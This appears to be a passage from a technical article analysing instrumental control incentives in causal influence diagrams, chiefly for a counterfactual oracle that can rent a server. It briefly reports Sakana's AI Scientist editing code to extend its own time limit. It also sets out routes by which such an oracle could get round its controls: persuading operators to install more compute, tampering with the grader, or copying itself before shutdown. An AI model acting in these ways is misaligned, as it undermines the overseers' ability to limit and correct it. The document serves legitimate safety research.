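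Turning the formula agent's answer from a decision into an ordinary variable with a fixed rule restored an incentive, but the same operation can hide an incentive that another system has. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019 using the example of actor-critic systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic" that predicts their reward. If the critic is the only decision-maker in the diagram, there is no ICI on the reward, although the system as a whole is trying to get it. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic contains this incentive.

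### AI systems and their own limits

Running this test on a real AI system would mean changing how useful extra compute is, or what it costs, and measuring how much of it the system obtains. None of the experiments below did this, though some came close.

In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each AI agent works for up to 10 hours with one graphics processor and a budget of 5 million tokens. It can check how much time and how many tokens it has left. It can also call its own underlying model for help, which uses tokens from the same budget. An output token counts twice as much as a newly processed input token and twenty times as much as an input token stored from earlier. The agent therefore has to choose how much of its budget to use on further thinking. But the total budget, the token weights and the model it can call are all fixed, so the set-up doesn't vary how much of the budget a given amount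 of thinking uses or how useful that thinking is.

The test would be easy to adapt. Doubling the charge for output tokens would make calls more expensive, and having a weaker model answer them would make them less useful. An agent that makes calls because they improve its results should make fewer in both cases, at least once it notices the change, while one that calls the model out of habit would carry on as before.

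AISI measured how well agents performed at token budgets from low to high, which gives the kind of curve an analyst needs for the saturation check. It also reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about \$10 on average. But because AISI set the budgets and measured performance, the results show how much more compute would help an agent, not whether the agent would try to get it. Extra tokens helped more on some tasks than on others, and performance on HealthBench plateaued early. An experimenter could therefore let agents buy tokens on tasks that plateau early and on tasks that don't, and see whether they buy more where tokens help.

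An agent that can't tell how much it needs could fail such a test even if it had the incentive. *BAGEN* (2026) tests whether agents can estimate this. Partway through a task, the agent sees how many tokens each turn has used and the limit for the whole task. It then estimates whether it can finish within the limit and, if so, gives a range for the tokens it still needs. The agent makes a forecast but buys nothing, so this doesn't test whether it responds to usefulness or price.

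A similar doubt applies to time. *Your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, predicted how long a task would take them, carried it out, and then estimated how long it had taken. The researchers also varied what information the agents had. They concluded that the agents were not aware of time. If agents misjudge their own running time, their failure to react to an extra hour is weak evidence that they have no use for it. The researchers did not vary how much the time was worth to the agents or what they had to give up to get it.

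In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI described The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs machine learning experiments. In one instance, its experiments ran past the time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sakana reported this as an observation and did not vary the benefits or drawbacks of extra time. The edit is consistent with an incentive to obtain time, but also with a habit learned from human programmers, who often respond to a timeout error by raising the limit. One could distinguish these explanations by repeating the experiments with a grader that ignores anything produced after the original limit, and telling the system about this rule. If the system still raised the limit as often, the prospect of better results would be a poor explanation for the edit.

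## A full analysis of a question-answering system that can rent a server

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an "Oracle AI" as a system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Such a system seems unlikely to have an incentive to acquire hardware. In their 2019 paper on incentives, Everitt and colleagues analysed a design meant to stop an oracle from manipulating the world through its answers, and concluded that it succeeds. Their system can only answer questions, so their conclusion does not cover everything a system does if it can also rent a server. The version with a server, its numbers and the comparison of diagrams below are unpublished.

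### The published diagrams

People act on an oracle's answers. If it predicts a stock price, traders use the prediction and move the price. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. An oracle that earns reward for correct answers can therefore gain by making self-fulfilling predictions.

The proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes in detail. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, a biased coin selects one of two modes for each query. In read mode, people read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not the answer is right. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. Once the truth is known, a machine gives a reward of 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong.

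```
Standard system
Query ───► Answer ───► World state ───► Reward
  │          │                            ▲
  └──────────┴────────────────────────────┘

Read mode (the reward is always 0)
Query ───► Answer ───► World state      Reward

Reward mode (nobody reads the answer)
Query ───► Answer      World state ───► Reward
  │          │                            ▲
  └──────────┴────────────────────────────┘
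```

In the standard system, the world state lies on a directed path from the answer to the reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on it. In read mode, nothing affects the reward, so control over the world state has no value. In reward mode, such control would be valuable because the system could make its answer come true, but the answer has no effect on the world. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world (what their 2021 paper calls value of control), it lacks the ability. An ICI requires both, so the system has no ICI on the world state in either mode.

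The system must not know the mode when it answers, or it would have no reason to answer well in read mode. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the system's answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the answer. The scoring rule $S$ gives the highest expected score to an answer equal to the expected value of $F$. The best answer is then $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value to expect if nobody ever sees the prediction.

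They tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If a company would make 6 when nobody sees a prediction, publishing one changes its profit to 70% of 6 plus 60% of the prediction. The counterfactual oracle should predict 6, and the company then makes 7.8 if that prediction is published. An oracle graded on the actual profit would do best to predict 10.5, because $4.2 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. The design therefore makes the answers people read somewhat less accurate, but it removes the oracle's incentive to make its predictions come true.

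The analyst needs a separate diagram for each mode. A single diagram with the coin as a node would need both the arrow from the answer to the world state and the arrow from the world state to the reward, so the path test would indicate an ICI on the world state. That incentive would be spurious, because each outcome of the coin toss disables one of the two arrows. Everitt and colleagues list the general problem as a limitation, noting that influence diagrams are not ideal when an earlier outcome determines part of the structure.

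### Renting before answering

Suppose the system can rent a server after it reads the query but before it answers, and that it doesn't yet know the mode. Every query is a yes-or-no question, and half of the right answers are "yes". The data supplied with the query determine the answers to nine in ten questions, and the rest depend on chance events that have not happened yet. The system can work out a fifth of the answers on its own computer and four fifths with the rented server. It guesses the rest, so its accuracy is 0.6 without the server and 0.9 with it. The server adds computing power but no new data.

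In reward mode, an accuracy of $a$ earns $a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$ on average, which is 0.2 without the server and 0.8 with it. If the coin selects reward mode one time in ten, renting is worth

$$0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.06.$$

At a fee of 0.05, the system nets 0.03 on average with the server and 0.02 without it, so it rents. It rents for every query, including the nine in ten for which its answer will earn nothing, because it can't tell which queries those are.

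The diagram for reward mode is now as follows, with the query left out for readability:

```
Rent (D1) ───► Server (C) ───► Answer (D2) ───► Reward (R) ◄─── World state (W)
```

Reward mode still cuts the arrow from the answer to the world state. In the original design, that was enough to remove the system's ability to influence the world, because the answer was its only action. But the path from renting to the reward doesn't use that arrow, so in reward mode, a system that makes mistakes can have both an incentive and the ability to control the server.

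An analyst can't avoid this by treating the server as part of the world state. In read mode the answer affects the world state. If the world state included the server, it would also affect the answer, creating a loop. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) notes that modellers can usually merge or split variables. Here, though, the server needs its own node because the system uses the server before answering.

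The objective rewards only the answer, not having a server. But a causal path runs from the decision to rent, through a machine in someone else's building, to the answer and then the reward. Limiting what the objective scores therefore doesn't limit what the system has reason to obtain, just as Bostrom's agent that cares about only one region of space has reason to gather resources elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar argument about oracles, without diagrams, in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that a goal of answering questions must produce subgoals of choosing efficient ways to solve problems, improving the system's code and acquiring necessary information. The standard diagram can represent only the last of these.

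### What each diagram concludes

Whether the incentive appears depends on how the analyst models the answer. The table gives the highest fee the system would pay, assuming it pays in both modes.

| Diagram | Link from server to answer | Half the right answers are "yes" | 70% are "yes" | Best possible answering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no server | None | No decision to rent | No decision to rent | No decision to rent |
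| Server, optimal answerer | Deleted as nonrequisite | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solver's report as an observation | Kept | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Fixed, fallible answering rule | Kept, as an ordinary causal arrow | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| A set of policies for each budget | The analyst must not delete it | 0.06 | 0.036 | 0 |

The optimal answerer is right 95% of the time on either machine, because it works out the 90% of questions that can be answered from the data and guesses the rest. Its average reward is 0.9 in reward mode, or 0.09 per query overall, and the server does not increase it. The other three diagrams all give 0.06 when half the right answers are "yes".

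The tests for spurious incentives give the following results:

- **Holding the answer fixed.** If the query, the answer and the world state stay the same, switching servers leaves the reward unchanged in all four diagrams that include a server. None of them rewards compute directly.
- **Using the best possible rule.** The 0.06 falls to 0 in all three repaired diagrams, so all of it came from mistakes that the server would have prevented.
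- **Checking whether the small budget is enough.** If the queries are so easy that the system's own computer also reaches 0.9, the server is worth 0 in every diagram.
- **Comparing the gain with the price.** At a fee of 0.1, the system does not rent in any of the diagrams, though the ICI remains in the three repaired ones.
- **Splitting the server into parts.** With separate nodes for processors and memory, switching both together gives 0.06 again in each repaired diagram and 0 with the optimal answerer.

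The last test is an experiment, which the oracle design makes easier because the experimenters control the coin. If the coin selects reward mode with probability $p$, the server is worth $0.6p$. A system that rents the server to get better answers should therefore pay up to 0.3 when reward mode occurs half the time and up to 0.6 when it always occurs. If the experimenters tell the system that it is in read mode, it should pay nothing. A system that rents the server out of habit would rent it in all these cases.

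As with the formula agent, changing the mix of right answers can show which repair fits best, because the three repaired diagrams then predict different highest fees.

Even a clear result wouldn't establish what the system intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention from an instrumental control incentive (ICI). Intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an ICI concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. Both have the same graphical criteria, so the diagram can't separate them.

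### When the server can affect the outcome

So far the server has only done calculations. A real server with an internet connection might also trade shares, send messages or interfere with the machine that grades the answers. If so, the diagram needs an arrow from the server to the world state or to the grader. In reward mode nobody reads the answer, but the system can still influence the outcome through the server.

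Suppose the server can make the outcome match the system's answer every time. The optimal answerer's accuracy then rises from 0.95 to 1, and its average reward in reward mode rises from 0.9 to 1. Renting is worth $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ to it, even though it doesn't need the extra calculation. This incentive doesn't depend on limits on thinking, and the analyst can detect it with the standard analysis after drawing the arrow.

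The tests distinguish this incentive from the earlier one. When the analyst holds the answer fixed but lets the server affect the outcome, the reward now changes with the server, and a value of 0.01 remains under the best possible answering rule. An experimenter could also ask questions whose answers no server can influence. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give theorem proving as an example, because a program can check the proof. On such questions, a system that rents to think would still have a reason to rent, but one that rents to influence outcomes would not, unless it could tamper with the checker.

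Everitt, Kumar and colleagues instead draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network. The diagram contains both the actual world and a hypothetical one in which nobody reads the answer, and only the hypothetical one affects the reward. If the designers also exclude the server's effects on the outcome from the hypothetical world, the incentive worth 0.01 disappears. The incentive worth 0.06 remains, because the server still improves the system's answer.

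*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a variant in which the answer stays hidden only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to choose its action. Designers could in principle also write a planning world in which renting the server doesn't change the system's accuracy. The system would then not rent the server at any positive fee, and the people who read its answers would lose the server's benefit.

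### What the design still guarantees

The published conclusion still holds for the answer. In reward mode the answer still can't affect the world, and in read mode the world still can't affect the reward, so no path runs from the answer through the world to the reward. Without such a path there can't be an ICI under any policy, so this holds for an oracle that makes mistakes as well as for an optimal one. A larger server might also make the system better at writing persuasive answers, but the reward gives it no reason to use the server for that.

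This guarantee covers only what the system has reason to do, so it doesn't rule out accidents. In the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one contributor worries that the system might produce a harmful message by chance while it is still learning. Another replies that nothing pushes the system towards such a message, which can be true even if the first contributor's worry is justified.

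The design doesn't guarantee that the system leaves the rest of the world alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume perfect "boxing", meaning that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers, and a system that can rent a server violates that assumption. They also rely on shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer. The shutdown comes too late to prevent a rental, and a program on the rented server could keep running afterwards. A contributor to the same discussion suggests that a sufficiently intelligent oracle might copy itself elsewhere before the shutdown. Access to a server would make that easier, though a system that values only the reward for the current query would gain nothing from a copy that survives a read-mode shutdown.

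Other systems on the server can also interfere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if one oracle's answer stays hidden, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. A rented server that hosts another question-answering system could create this situation unintentionally.

### Removing the rental, capping it or charging for it

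If the designers remove the decision to rent, no path runs from the system's actions to the server within a query, so the ICI disappears. In the repaired diagrams, control over the server is still worth 0.06. The system would therefore gain from control over compute that it doesn't have, just as it would from control over the world state in reward mode. The designers can rent the server themselves if they want the better answers.

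This works only if the system maximises its reward for one query at a time. Suppose it maximises total reward, and one of its answers could persuade its operators to install the larger server for the next 100 queries. People read that answer with probability 0.9, so if they always comply, the system gains an expected $0.9 \times 100 \times 0.06 = 5.4$ on later queries. Even if the persuasive answer is certain to be wrong, the system loses only $0.1 \times (0.2 + 1) = 0.12$ on the current query. The reward for the current query is still 0 in read mode, but rewards for later queries depend on what the operators do after reading the answer. The guarantee against manipulation therefore fails too, even though answering is the system's only action.

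A cap on useful compute removes the incentive to rent for better answers only if the system is equally accurate with and without the server. If the cap lowers accuracy with the server from 0.9 to 0.7, renting is still worth $0.1 \times (0.4 - 0.2) = 0.02$. If the cap lowers it to 0.6, renting is worth nothing, but people then read answers that are right 60% of the time instead of 90%. The cap also doesn't stop the system from using a server to influence the outcome, because placing a trade takes very little compute.

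A charge discourages renting without removing the ICI, and its effect depends on when the system pays. If the fee applies in both modes, anything above 0.06 is enough. But a designer who simply subtracts the fee from the reward will find that read mode cancels it, because the reward there is 0 whatever the system does. The system then pays only one time in ten, and rents whenever

$$0.1 \times (0.8 - \text{fee}) > 0.1 \times 0.2,$$

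that is, whenever the fee is below 0.6. A fee of 0.1 would stop the system from renting if it applied in both modes, but not if it applied only in reward mode. To make the charge work at the lower level, the designers have to subtract it in read mode too. The reward there is then no longer always 0, but it depends only on whether the system rented, so the change doesn't give the system a reason to influence the world through its answer.
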